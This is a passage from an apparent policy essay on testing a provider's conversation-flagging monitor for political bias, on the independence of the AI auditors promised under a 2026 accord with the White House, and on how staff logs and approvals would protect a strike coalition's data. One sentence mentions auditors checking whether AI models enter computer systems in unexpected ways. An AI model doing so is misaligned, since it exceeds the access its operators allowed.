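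Comparing the requests pair by pair can provide stronger evidence. If the monitor flagged both requests in ten of the pairs, those ten show no preference. That leaves five pairs in which it flagged only the supporter's request and 20 in which it flagged only the opponent's. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 0.4% of the time. The auditor could also run a larger test with 4,000 requests per side. At the same rates, the monitor would flag 60 requests from supporters and 120 from opponents, a split that chance alone would produce about once in 100,000 tests.

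Forty-five flags are far too few to test what reviewers do next. If reviewers asked for names in a tenth of these cases, the auditor would be comparing one or two disclosures with three. The auditor would do better to put matched files directly into the reviewers' queue without telling them which ones are tests. With 200 files per side, chance would produce a gap as large as 20 disclosures against 40 less than 1% of the time. The outside approver would have to know about the tests, so that nobody reported an invented person to the police.

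A monitor that exempts officials' accounts could pass all these tests and still be unfair, so the auditor should also publish which kinds of accounts the monitor covers. The auditor should repeat the tests after every change of government, because a monitor that treated both sides equally under one president may not do so under the next.

### The auditors due by December 31

Six American companies will soon have outside auditors who might run such a test. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, the White House announced that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline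 for external auditor*).

Auditors with access to a copy of the monitor and to the search logs could do the work described here. But the AI labs' commitment to hire auditors covers how AI models behave, such as whether they enter computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the announced deadlines concerns political bias or employees who read users' conversations. Stan (2026) also reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

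The larger problem is that the companies made this agreement with the government, which is one of the parties an auditor would have to check. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines and also oversees agencies that can demand users' data. An auditor who found that a company's monitor flagged the president's opponents twice as often as his supporters would have to report this to a client that wants good relations with the task force. No public evidence shows that the government intends to influence the auditors' findings, but a test for partisan bias is useful only if the losing side believes the result.

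A company could fix much of this in the auditor's contract. The contract would have the auditor check for political bias and review staff searches, and let the auditor publish results without approval from the company or the government. It would run for a fixed term, so nobody could dismiss the auditor over an awkward finding. Legislators from both main parties could choose a second team to repeat the test. Without such terms, the auditors hired by December 31 may improve model safety, but they shouldn't certify that a monitor is politically neutral.

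### The strike coalition's files

Suppose the monitor flags 90 of the strike coalition's 400 conversations and groups them into two files. A reviewer reads in the summary that users of about 40 accounts are working on workplace lists, emergency powers and a schedule of messages. The summary contains no sign of violence or deception, so the reviewer has to close both files.

A suspicious reviewer might go on to persuade a colleague that the coalition's secrecy about dates looks like deception. The two would then read the coalition's plans, which is already an intrusion. But the outside approver should refuse to give them any names, because a lawful strike isn't on the list of misuse. The log would record who opened the text and what reason they gave.

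A manager might want to give the ministry the names of everyone who discussed the strike. The software would reject a search for "general strike". If the manager pasted in a leaflet instead, the search would return at most 50 of the 3,000 accounts, and getting the rest would take at least 59 more searches, all logged. An engineer who copied the records directly from the database would get all 3,000, but the next comparison of the two counts would reveal the gap. The ministry might have the names by then, so the system would expose the copying but not prevent it.

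A court order would bypass most of these stages, since the outside approver can't overrule a judge. The provider could contest the order, as EFF asks companies to do with bulk demands. It could later include the order in its published statistics, with the number of accounts affected.

If the ministry sent soldiers to take the servers, none of the approval rules would stop them. Copies of the log in other countries would still show whose files the provider's staff had opened before the soldiers arrived, and a court could later use those copies as evidence.
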